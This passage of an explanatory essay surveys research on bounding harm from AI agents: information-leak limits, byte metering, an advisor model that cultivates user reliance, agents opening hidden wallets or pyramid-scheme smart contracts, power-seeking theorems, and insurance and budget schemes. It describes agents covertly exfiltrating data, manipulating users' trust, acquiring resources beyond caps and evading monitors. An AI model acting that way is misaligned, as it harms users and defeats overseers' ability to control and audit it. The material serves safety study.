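$$\Pr(\text{correct guess of } U \text{ from } Y) \;\le\; 2^{\ell} \times \Pr(\text{best guess of } U \text{ without } Y)$$

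The chance of blindly guessing a random 40-bit password is about one in 1.1 trillion, and after a leak of 10 bits it is still at most one in 1.1 billion. But the theorem gives no protection for one patient's diagnosis. If 1 percent of patients have a disease, someone who knows nothing about a particular patient can guess that they don't have it and be right 99 percent of the time. A leak of one bit doubles the theorem's limit to 198 percent, which doesn't rule out guessing correctly every time.

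Issa and colleagues also show that the same factor applies to any expected gain that cannot be negative. A thief who expects to make $1 without a leak can expect at most $1,024 with a leak of 10 bits. A limit on bits therefore limits harm if the harm is proportional to the thief's gain. But the limit on the gain doubles with every extra bit, and at 81 bits it is about $2.4 × 10²⁴, which is too high to be useful.

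The theorem depends on how the bits are counted. Issa and colleagues give an example, due to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, that can be worked out for a 64-bit key. One system reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while a second always reveals the first nine bits. Measured by *mutual information*, the usual average, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second 9, so the first appears slightly safer. Yet an attacker has at least a one-in-eight chance of getting the key from the first system, against about one in 36 quadrillion from the second. Under *maximal leakage*, the stricter measure Issa and colleagues use, the first leaks about 61 bits and the second 9. An average can hide this risk even when no sender is choosing anything.

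### Is this only data compression?

Schroeder de Witt argues that the danger lies in what the sender chooses to keep. He agrees up to a point that the two agents are just compressing data, using their shared knowledge as a codebook that both hold in advance. Information theory has always allowed for codebooks, and the leakage bound survives because classical confinement already permits any code. But ordinary compression tries to preserve as much of the original as it can, and a copy of the clinic's records squeezed into 81 bits would be worthless. The list of ten patients leaves out nearly everything in the records but keeps the part that hurts people.

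The sceptic has a better case against the argument's novelty. Security researchers have long measured leaks by what an attacker stands to gain, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, and Issa and colleagues allow for an attacker who picks the question only after seeing the leak. Schroeder de Witt makes the narrower claim that researchers working on confinement kept judging systems by their capacity, and that in earlier models the analyst decides in advance what counts as a gain, whereas agents can pick the most harmful fact for themselves. Moskowitz and Kang had made part of this modest claim in 1994. It still matters in practice because people who set limits for agents are now counting bits again.

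Another objection is that better AI also helps the defence, since a more capable monitor should catch more leaks. Schroeder de Witt replies that monitors mostly help find and shrink channels, which does not make the remaining bits less harmful, while more capable agents get better at choosing which bits to send. That seems right for a fact as small as a diagnosis. For larger secrets, a good monitor could well shrink the channel enough to protect them, and his note contains no experiments showing how often each case arises.

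### Charging an agent for what it reads

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon software for running groups of agents under fixed permissions. The permissions determine which files and websites an agent can reach, but an agent allowed to read the payroll and fetch a public web page could hide payroll data in its web requests. An appendix therefore sets out a way to limit such leaks, but the current version of L3M does not implement it.

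In this design, every piece of stored data is labelled by kind, such as payroll or personal information. When an agent reads a file, the software adds the number of bytes read to the agent's running total for that kind. It counts the bytes when the agent reads them because the agent may then summarise the data, translate it or mix it with something else, and nobody can tell afterwards which words in the output came from which file.

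The limit then follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about where it came from. For a secret S, the agent's internal state after reading, and its output,

$$I(S;\text{output}) \;\le\; I(S;\text{state}) \;\le\; \text{bytes of } S \text{ read}$$

where I is mutual information. If an agent has read 64 bytes of payroll data, it can write a thousand pages and still reveal no more than 64 bytes about the payroll.

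A second total counts the bytes the agent sends out after it has read data of that kind. The software charges each outgoing message at its full length, since the secret could be in any part of it. The leak can't be larger than either total:

$$\text{leak} \le \min(\text{bytes read},\ \text{bytes sent})$$

The limit has to be the smaller of two totals for the whole run: the bytes the agent has read and the bytes it has sent. In the paper's example, an agent that has read 64 bytes sends two requests of 50 bytes each, or 100 bytes in total, so the limit is 64. Taking the smaller figure for each request separately would give 50 + 50 = 100, which is more than the agent read.

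Eisenach and colleagues state that the bound holds "only if no edge escapes the meter", where an edge is any boundary that data crosses to enter or leave an agent. This is complete mediation again, applied to information. Their design treats any route without its own rule as confidential, so it overcounts the data on a forgotten route rather than missing it. But L3M leaves side channels, such as the timing of an agent's actions, out of scope. It also cannot control what an agent writes to the person it works for, who may paste the text anywhere.

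The same accounting can make a leak very small. L3M's permissions already let an owner split a job between a private agent, which can read the company's source code but has no internet access, and a researcher, which can search the web but cannot read the code. If the private agent can send the researcher only one message, padded to a fixed length of k bytes, at most 8k bits of the code can get out, however much the researcher writes. If the message is limited to a choice from a menu of 256 options, at most 8 bits can get out, however many files the private agent has read. These limits assume that no other information passes between the two agents, including through the number and timing of their messages.

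This is a real improvement on a dollar limit, because the owner can check a figure instead of hoping that the agent will be discreet. But the figure is still in bytes. At the clinic, an agent could read all 1,000 records and send out 11 bytes, enough to hold the 81-bit list. The smaller of the two totals would correctly be 11 bytes, yet all ten patients would be exposed. The 64 bytes in the paper's example could hold the list six times. Even a one-byte choice from a menu can answer a yes-or-no question about each of eight named patients.

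Labels make the count reflect harm more closely because an owner can set a different limit for each kind of data. The clinic could give diagnoses their own label and a limit of zero, which would stop an agent from sending anything out after reading them. But someone at the clinic would have to know beforehand that the diagnoses were the dangerous part, and remember to limit prescriptions too, because an agent can often work out an unseen diagnosis from the drugs a patient takes.

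## Why a limit checked once fails when an agent can gain influence or resources

A limit of 100 bits will mean the same thing next year as it does today, but the meaning of other limits changes because the agent's own work changes the quantities the owner measured when he set them. These quantities include how far people follow the agent's advice and how much money, computing power and access it controls.

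### An agent that can only give advice

Suppose the manufacturer finds out about the price list, takes away his agent's payment account, email and browser, and lets it only advise him. The agent now spends nothing, and he can ignore any recommendation he dislikes.

Safety researchers have long found this arrangement attractive, on the reasoning that even a system with bad goals can't do much harm if it can't do anything. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. This is a form of *boxing*, which means restricting a system's connections to the world rather than changing its inner workings. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that even an oracle would be hard to control. The obvious weakness is that the system can affect the world through a reader who acts on its answers, and no meter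 covers that route.

That route may be narrow at first, when he checks everything, and widen later. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every turn and could not find the way herself, though her goals have not changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the assistant Claude, rates this kind of dependence on a scale whose lower end describes people who treat the AI as one tool among many.

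### How reliance grows

Adam Oberman, a mathematician at McGill University, writes ε for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person acts as the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. At ε = 0 he ignores the advisor, and at ε = 1 the advisor might as well be acting directly. From one round to the next, ε changes as follows:

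$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

η(mₜ) is how strongly the message in round t builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor 1 − εₜ is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so reliance grows more slowly as that share shrinks. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, the next value of ε is 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.208.

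The advisor has two kinds of message. It can *answer*, which is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance, or it can *cultivate*, with a message that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Its reward in each round is the user's approval,

$$r = q + \alpha\varepsilon$$

where q is approval for the content of the message. The term αε is extra approval from a user who has stopped second-guessing the advisor and so rates the same answer higher. A cultivating message lowers q by c once, but it raises ε, and with it the approval in every later round. It is an investment, and whether it pays depends on how much later rounds count.

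The discount factor γ sets how much later rounds count. With γ at 0.95, approval in the next round is worth 95 percent as much as approval now, and approval in the round after that about 90 percent. Oberman associates a high γ with assistants that have long memories and long relationships with their users.

### When cultivating pays

Oberman's worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, with no fading. Starting from zero reliance, one cultivating message costs 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The discounted total of those gains is

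$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + \dots) = 0.01 \times 19 = 0.19$$

which is more than the cost, so the message pays. For other values of γ, the first cultivating message pays when

$$\gamma > \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c} = \frac{0.1}{0.11} \approx 0.909$$

An advisor with a lower γ does best by always answering. At γ = 0.95, it does best by cultivating for a while and then stopping, because each cultivating message leaves less independent behaviour for the next one to convert. A cultivating message returns 0.19 × (1 − ε), which falls to its cost of 0.1 when ε reaches about 0.47. Starting from zero, ε is 1 − 0.99ᵏ after k cultivating rounds, so this takes 64 rounds. Oberman proves that when reliance does not fade, the best policy is to do all the cultivating first and only answer after that.

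To connect reliance with harm, suppose the person chooses in every round between a hard task he values at 1 and an easy one he values at 0. Without advice, he always does the hard one. The advisor's answering and cultivating messages both recommend the easy one, so at ε = 0.47 he does it in about 47 percent of rounds and loses that share of the value. If γ were 0.99, the advisor would keep sending cultivating messages until ε was about 0.90.

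### What a check at launch proves

A safety team might test this advisor at launch, find that users ignore it, and certify that ε is 0. It might also require that no message change a person's behaviour by more than the current ε. Oberman gives a theorem about such checks under the heading "Boxing bounds a parameter, not the loss".

Every message passes the second check automatically, because someone who follows advice a share ε of the time can't be moved by more than ε. The best policy raises ε from the certified 0 to 0.47 while the messages keep passing. Oberman also proves that the launch value alone doesn't limit the loss. For any loss short of total, some value of γ makes the advisor in the example exceed it. Other deployments may cause very little loss, but a certificate that leaves out γ can't be used to tell them apart from this one.

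The check on messages can never fail, because it compares each message with the current ε. A fixed threshold would be stricter, but a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do anyway. Such a message changes nothing in that round, so it passes at any threshold. Stricter checking would help more with the launch certificate, since a team that measured reliance again every month would notice it rising. Oberman leaves such adaptive checks out of the paper. The theorem is a reason to repeat the measurement, but it does not show much about how well repeating it would work.

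### Capping reliance or wiping the memory

Suppose instead that something outside the conversation keeps ε at or below a cap ε̄ in every round. Oberman proves that the value a person can still guarantee himself then falls short of what he could achieve alone by at most

$$\frac{\bar\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The most he could achieve alone is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A 5 percent cap then allows a loss of 5, half the maximum, because one bad step can spoil all the rounds after it. In the two-task example, where nothing carries over between rounds, a 5 percent cap limits the loss to 5 percent.

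The advisor still has a reason to cultivate influence up to the cap. Somebody also has to enforce the cap, and Oberman points out that the people in any institution that did so would use AI themselves.

A reset works on the incentive. If reliance returns to zero after every session, a cultivating message has to pay for itself before the session ends. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 rounds in which to earn back its cost:

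| Session length | Cost of cultivating in round 1 | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.1000 | 0.0973 |
| 16 rounds | 0.1000 | 0.1020 |

The best policy never cultivates in 15-round sessions. In a 16-round session, it cultivates only in the first message, and reliance reaches only 1 percent. In a 50-round session, it cultivates in 27 rounds, and reliance reaches about 24 percent.

The weakness of the reset is that wiping the assistant's memory does not remove the user's trust in it or his habit of relying on it. Oberman allows for this by setting the starting level above zero after each reset, and notes that a reset does little to limit influence over a user who already trusts the assistant.

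Neither the cap nor the resets undo what has already happened. Suppose the advisor tells the manufacturer in every round to sell his machines, and the cap holds his reliance at 5 percent. The chance that he still owns them after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and once he has sold them, lower reliance doesn't bring them back. Resets don't prevent the sale either, because an advisor that rebuilds a little reliance in each session eventually persuades him. Oberman therefore counts the damage to a person's situation separately from his loss of control over what happens next, and the cap limits only the loss of control.

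The accounting also credits an advisor for its help. An advisor that always recommends what the user would have chosen causes him no loss, even if he relies on it heavily. But he can guarantee himself less than before, because he could not resist the recommendations if they turned bad.

### What the model leaves out

People in Oberman's model either obey the advice or ignore it. The model leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who is told to make an unexpected turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. Competent managers use consultants in much this way. Oberman shows that someone who makes the best use of the messages can guarantee himself at least as much as someone who disregards them when making his own plans, so the formula above may overstate his loss. Misleading advice could also harm a real manager by leading him to the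 wrong conclusion, which the model does not measure.

The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skill when they stop practising. It assumes that reliance depends on how the advisor behaves, but not on the quality of its advice. Oberman calls the growth equation a caricature, and the numbers in the example are not estimates from real users.

The result is sensitive to those numbers. If reliance faded by 5 percent a round, the threshold for γ would rise from 0.909 to 0.952, and the advisor in the example would never cultivate. So the model proves that a launch check can fail in this way, but finding out how often it does would require experiments on persuasion and reliance.

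### A cap on one wallet

Oberman compares cultivating reliance to acquiring resources, because both use what the advisor has now to get more later. The comparison works in the other direction too. Suppose the manufacturer gives his agent its payment account back with the $500 cap. The agent spends $50 on a server, runs a small paid service on it, and has customers pay into a wallet that it set up itself. If it reinvests everything and the money grows by 20 percent a month (an invented rate), then after t months it has

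$$50 \times 1.2^{\,t}$$

dollars outside the capped account. That is more than $500 after 13 months and about $4,000 after two years, while the capped account shows one payment of $50. Reliance at least can't go above 1, but money has no such ceiling.

Other resources may not show up as a payment. A password that the agent reads in a shared file costs nothing and may open an account with no limit. Free trials provide computing power. A cap on one account limits the agent only if someone also prevents it from gaining resources elsewhere or counts the resources it does gain.

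Cryptocurrency makes the counting harder. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that banks provide a useful check on ordinary money because they can identify customers, freeze accounts and often reverse payments. No single institution can do these things on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. Its addresses come from cryptographic keys and carry no names, so the manufacturer might see a wallet on the public ledger without learning that it belongs to his agent. The guard in Ghosh's *Proof-Gated Signing* wouldn't help, because it protects only a wallet whose key it holds.

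Shutting the agent down may not stop the harm either. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically, and usually nobody can change it once it is running. Marino and Juels imagine an owner who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, which keeps taking people's money after the agent has stopped. An agent could also raise money through ordinary, harmless-looking trading and spend it on computing power for cyberattacks.

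The pyramid scheme is hypothetical, and Marino and Juels concede several gaps in their argument. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money often check identities. The issuers of some stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. Investigators can sometimes trace payments because the ledger is public, and transactions on the Ethereum blockchain have been reversed at least once. Money an agent gains this way is hard but not always impossible to recover.

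Marino and Juels propose limits on funding and spending, and wallets that require a human's signature as well as the agent's. Both work only on wallets that somebody knows about, so they also want developers to test every agent before release for its ability to learn to use cryptocurrency, even if nobody intends the agent to have any. An agent that can write software could build its own cryptocurrency tools from common programming libraries.

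### Would an agent go looking for resources?

An agent told to make money has an obvious reason to open a second wallet. For agents with other tasks, the usual argument is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Money is one example. Staying switched on is another, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in a line that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats.

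Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in 2021. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the mathematical version, an agent moves between states and collects a reward R in each. The power of a state s is

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

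where V*_R(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and the average runs over the rewards it might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for simply being there already.

The theorem concerns the different ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose one choice leaves open the same options as another, except that the states have different names, and also leaves open some more. Then at least as many shuffles favour the choice with more options as favour the other. For example, say an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and pick between two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward goes to a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. If staying on offered nine states instead of two, it would be best in nine-tenths of the assignments.

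The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents that care about the distant future will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorem shows much less than people assume. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The claim that an agent will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity is stronger still.

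He also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Then either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

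Thorstad's last objection seems the strongest. An agent acts on the values it has, and we learn little about it from the fact that most reshuffled versions of those values would favour something else. Someone who helps an old woman across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Developers also train agents rather than assigning them values at random, and Thorstad expects capable agents to learn a good deal about what people want, even from imperfect training.

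In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the idea. He considers an agent that has randomly generated goals and chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. If one option lets the agent bring about everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Gaining money, energy or computing power comes close to this, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every possible goal idealises quite a bit.

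Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent will choose. For example, an agent might face four equally likely outcomes and have two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, because it then gets a good result for certain instead of with a chance of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney expects his results to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-total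 power than in a world of many competing powers like the present one.

Most of this dispute is about whether AI systems will disempower humanity, but a $500 cap can fail under the much weaker assumption that one agent finds a second account useful and treats opening it as acceptable. Thorstad's comparison to bank robbery fits this case poorly, because signing up for a free trial or accepting supplier credit may look like doing the job well. His point about scruples matters more for stolen passwords, which a well-trained agent might decline to use. Oberman's argument about advice avoids the dispute because it requires only that the agent be rewarded for the user's approval, with no assumption about random goals.

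Training an agent not to acquire resources may not solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalizing visible power-seeking could reward power-seeking that is discreet or that happens where nobody monitors closely. If the manufacturer punishes only gains that appear in the capped account, the agent could learn to keep its gains somewhere else.

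## Whether one sum can cover unlike harms

An owner who cannot prevent every leak or hidden account might instead put a price on the harm and set aside enough money to pay for it. Banks do this for bad loans, and insurers do it for car crashes. In 2026 several research groups proposed similar arrangements for AI agents. The proposals differ mainly in which losses they count and who can claim the money.

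### Escrow, premium and collateral

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Wenyue Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, sets out who holds which money while an agent does a job. In its worked example, a man named Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy and the company that runs the agent sign an agreement on the task, the deadline and a $2 fee.
2. Andy pays the fee into *escrow*, an account from which neither side can take money alone.
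3. An *underwriter*, a firm that takes on other people's risks for payment, assesses the job. It charges Andy a *premium* of $0.20 for cover and asks the agent's company for $1 of *collateral*, a deposit that the company can lose if the job fails.
4. Andy releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and hands in the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement. If the exchange went as agreed, the company receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If not, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to a limit.

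If Andy refuses the premium, or the company refuses the deposit, he can still go ahead at his own risk. A job that risks none of his money beyond the fee, such as making slides, needs only the escrow.

Suppose the agent loses all $10 and the policy covers it. The underwriter takes the $1 deposit and pays the other $9 itself, having collected $0.20. At those prices, it loses money if more than about 2.2 percent of such jobs fail. The scheme therefore depends on estimating failure rates well, which Hua and colleagues regard as the real bottleneck.

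They tested it on 5,000 simulated jobs with a median stake of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15 percent. If M is the money at stake, p̂ the estimated chance of failure and s the share of M that the deposit covers, the premium is

$$\Pi = (1+\lambda)\,\hat p\,(1-s)\,M$$

where λ is the underwriter's markup. With perfect estimates and no markup, the scheme cut users' average loss by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in the red. A 10 percent markup kept it solvent. A 100 percent markup reduced the share of jobs with cover from 45 to 13 percent, and the cut in losses to 24 percent. Users did best, with losses down by as much as 91 percent, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risks. One that missed every risk charged nothing and ended more than $67,000 down. These figures show how the parts of the scheme pull against each other, but they don't predict a real market,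 and the authors did not try to match one.

Only the user can make a claim. In the manufacturer's case, the $40 worth of boxes would arrive, the evaluator would pass the job, and the escrow would release the fee. Hua and colleagues list defamation and privacy harm among the failures that cause real damage but have no agreed monetary measure, and leave them to later research.

### Paying for a repair or for a broken promise

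A scheme called Recourse repairs the damage first and pays only for what is left. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe it in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, using the example of an agent that deletes too much from a customer's database. Before the agent starts, the company that runs it registers a contract that names the database, a backup, the kinds of loss covered and a formula for the payout. The company also deposits enough to pay the maximum. After the accident, software restores the backup, measures the missing rows and the downtime, and calculates the payment. If the database provider has signed the records, the customer gets the money unless somebody disputes the claim in time. If only the agent's own company can vouch for the records, the claim goes to an arbitrator.

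In tests on a trial database, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well, so the reduction came from the agreement and the deposit, not from the blockchain Recourse runs on.

Recourse can guarantee a limit on losses because it covers only those that the parties can bound and document beforehand. It excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damaged reputations. A company can't make a data leak eligible by writing a maximum payout into the contract, because that would limit the payment, not the damage.

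*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that pays a set sum when an agent breaks a promise, so nobody has to measure the damage. The company behind the agent records a promise that a program can check, such as "the agent will email only people on this list". It also sets the payout, say 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency), and deposits a reserve, say 1 ether, which covers ten claims. Software logs the agent's tool calls and publishes digital fingerprints of the log, so that later changes can be detected. A user who spots a broken promise files a claim, and an independent verifier runs the check on the log. If the company has not produced the log after three days, the user wins the claim.

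The rules caught at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the 709 test runs that contained any. This share rose to 79.8 percent when some of the agents also kept structured records of things like what the user had approved. False alarms occurred in about 7 percent of runs without violations.

The payout is the same whatever the damage, and each promise pays at most once per session, so an agent that emails a thousand strangers costs the company no more than one that emails a single stranger. If the rival was not on the approved list, emailing it the price list broke the promise, and the manufacturer collects the payout even though the supplier lost $20,000 and cannot file a claim. Nobody would receive a payout for the false review. When Cheng Hua and colleagues compared their rules with nine reported incidents, they marked only one as "no fit", an agent's published attack on a software maintainer,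 because deciding whether a text is defamatory takes judgement.

### A budget for the whole fleet

All three schemes deal with one job or session at a time. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) describe a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day and has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. When a supplier's price starts to climb, all 50 agents sensibly decide to buy at the same time. Each order passes its own check, even though together the orders could exceed what the company can tolerate.

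An irreversibility budget tracks all the agents' losses on one ledger. Before each action, the system adds the loss likely to remain after any refund, cancellation or repair, and it blocks the action if the total would exceed the budget. A draft order that the company can cancel uses less of the budget than a signed long-term contract. Because nobody knows the final loss yet, the system uses a cautious estimate that the real loss should exceed only 5 percent of the time. For the simulated orders, this estimate was 52 percent of the order's value, although the average loss was only 25 percent. A typical $15,000 order used $7,800 of the budget, so the budget allowed about 32 such orders.

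In all 300 simulated runs, the separate checks approved every order and the fleet's exposure went over its limit, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit, or $12 million. With the shared ledger, exposure never went over the limit and averaged about half of it.

The figure of 48 is so high partly because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler held the limit at $250,000 while the fleet grew. Exposure rose by about $12,000 for each agent, and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably set a higher limit. But no limit is safe if each check covers only one order and nobody adds up the total. An alarm that stops the fleet once losses reach the limit doesn't solve this either, because it reacts to orders that have already gone through. When loss reports were delayed, exposure with such an alarm still reached 2.2 times the limit.

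The ledger has costs of its own. It let through only 14 percent of the orders in the rush, and afterwards it had little left for routine purchases until the budget reset. It also guarantees only that the *charges* stay within the budget. The losses stay within it only if the charges are right, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways in which they could be wrong:

| Error in the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
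|---|---|
| Every charge was half what it should have been | 32% |
| Colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The rush itself cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 percent | 59% |

Charges that were four times too high did no such harm, but they blocked 95 percent of the value the agents wanted to spend. Raising the charges after a rush began helped only if the software noticed the rush almost immediately. An owner who isn't sure of a price should therefore set it too high and accept the blocked orders.

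Financial losses are also the easiest to add up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that exposed data, downtime and damaged reputations are hard to measure in a common unit and may need separate budgets. The ledger could have stopped the email containing the price list only if somebody had estimated beforehand how much sending it would cost, without knowing which customers the supplier would lose.

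### Why capital may not work for agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, doubt that any sum of money can do for agents what capital does for a bank. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the argument is their own and not the Fed's. A bank's *capital* is the money it holds against unexpectedly large losses. If ρ(X) is the extra capital a bank needs because it holds the investments X, then adding an amount of cash m reduces the need by exactly m:

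$$\rho(X+m) = \rho(X) - m$$

One dollar of capital absorbs one dollar of loss, wherever the loss arises. Nagaraj and Lee give three arguments that this rule does not hold for AI agents.

- **Unlike harms share no unit.** In a single session, an agent may leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and no defensible exchange rate connects them. Nagaraj and Lee would keep a separate total for each kind of harm, with some limits that no gain elsewhere can offset.
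- **Safeguards do not add up.** An agent's owner relies on human review, narrow permissions and the ability to undo mistakes. He cannot use spare hours of review to restore a deleted file. Two safeguards that each stop half of all errors will together stop three-quarters if they fail independently, but only half if they miss the same errors.
- **Money does not undo an irreversible loss.** A bank can replace lost money with other money, but nobody can call back a leaked file.

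The paper concludes, and offers a theorem to prove, that only prevention works against irreversible harm. But the theorem assumes much of this conclusion, because it takes for granted that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption does not always hold, since a person who has to approve every email before it is sent can stop a leak.

More worrying for an underwriter, their analysis also shows that one successful attack can increase the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its reach all at once. Expected loss is usually estimated by multiplying these three together. In a worked example with invented numbers, the true average loss was 2.1 times what the separate averages implied, and the loss at the 99.9th percentile was 210 times the average. Agents built on the same model also share its flaws, so a single flaw can hit every agent an insurer covers on the same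 day, whereas one fire would spare most houses insured across many towns. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found signs of this in logs from public tests, where one planted instruction led on average 84 percent of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. The Agentic Risk Standard's simulation did not expose its underwriter to such shared failures, because each job failed or succeeded independently of the others.

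### What courts and insurers do instead

Courts and legislatures routinely put prices on unlike harms. Under New York's workers' compensation law, a lost arm is worth 312 weeks of benefits and a lost thumb is worth 75. In 2023 a jury in Washington awarded $148 million to two election workers whom the lawyer Rudy Giuliani had falsely accused of fraud. Insurers price such harms too, and standard business liability policies have long covered libel and slander.

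Harms with no natural common unit can therefore still be compensated, but somebody has to choose the exchange rate. A legislature chose New York's rate in public and can change it, whereas a company that scores its own agents' permissions chooses in private. Even a law that lists harms separately can imply a rate. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), a bill drafted by Anthropic would let the government block a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, which works out at $20 million a person.

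But courts set damages after the harm, when they can hear from the person who suffered it. An insurer has to set a figure beforehand, and handles the uncertainty largely by capping what it will pay. Someone with a $1 million policy can still do $148 million of damage. The policy limit protects the insurer much as the $500 cap protects the manufacturer.

Nagaraj and Lee are right that safeguards don't add up like dollars, and nothing courts do changes this. That is a good reason not to treat hours of review as capital, but a weaker reason not to hold actual money, because money does add up, and the same dollar can compensate someone for a leak or a libel.

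Courts have never required damages to undo an irreversible loss. A widow's award, for example, replaces her husband's income. If the clinic whose records leaked had $1 million set aside, it could pay each of the ten patients $100,000 for a lost job, though people would still know their diagnoses. The payments would be worth having, as long as the fund still had money when the claims arrived. Money fails more completely when the harm is too large for any fund to cover, or when nobody is left to compensate.

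Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, accept that compensation cannot undo every harm and try to prevent breaches instead. In their design, an agent must supply a proof that each action respects an agreed contract, and a separate program checks the proof before the action runs. A sample contract for a travel agent caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows the agent to send a passport only to one consulate. Nobody has to decide how many euros a misdirected passport is worth, because the contract limits spending and passport sharing separately. Ciliberto and his co-authors admit, however, that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms.

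### Penalising every side effect

Some researchers have tried to do without a list of harms. From about 2018, they trained agents by trial and reward and penalised them for changing the world more than the task required. The usual example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room because nobody told it that the vase mattered.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state x that the agent has brought about with the state b that would have followed if it had done nothing. The penalty, called *relative reachability*, is

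$$d(x,b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(0,\; R(b,s) - R(x,s)\big)$$

where S is the set of possible states and R measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If there are ten possible states and four contain an intact vase, breaking the vase puts those four out of reach and costs up to 0.4. Moving a chair costs almost nothing, because the robot can move it back.

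Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They gave the agent n extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them. In its simplest form the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

where Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses. An agent that opened a second account would therefore incur a penalty even if the account was free, which is more than a spending cap can manage. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli showed that a single random extra goal could reduce side effects in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can easily wreck patterns of living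 cells.

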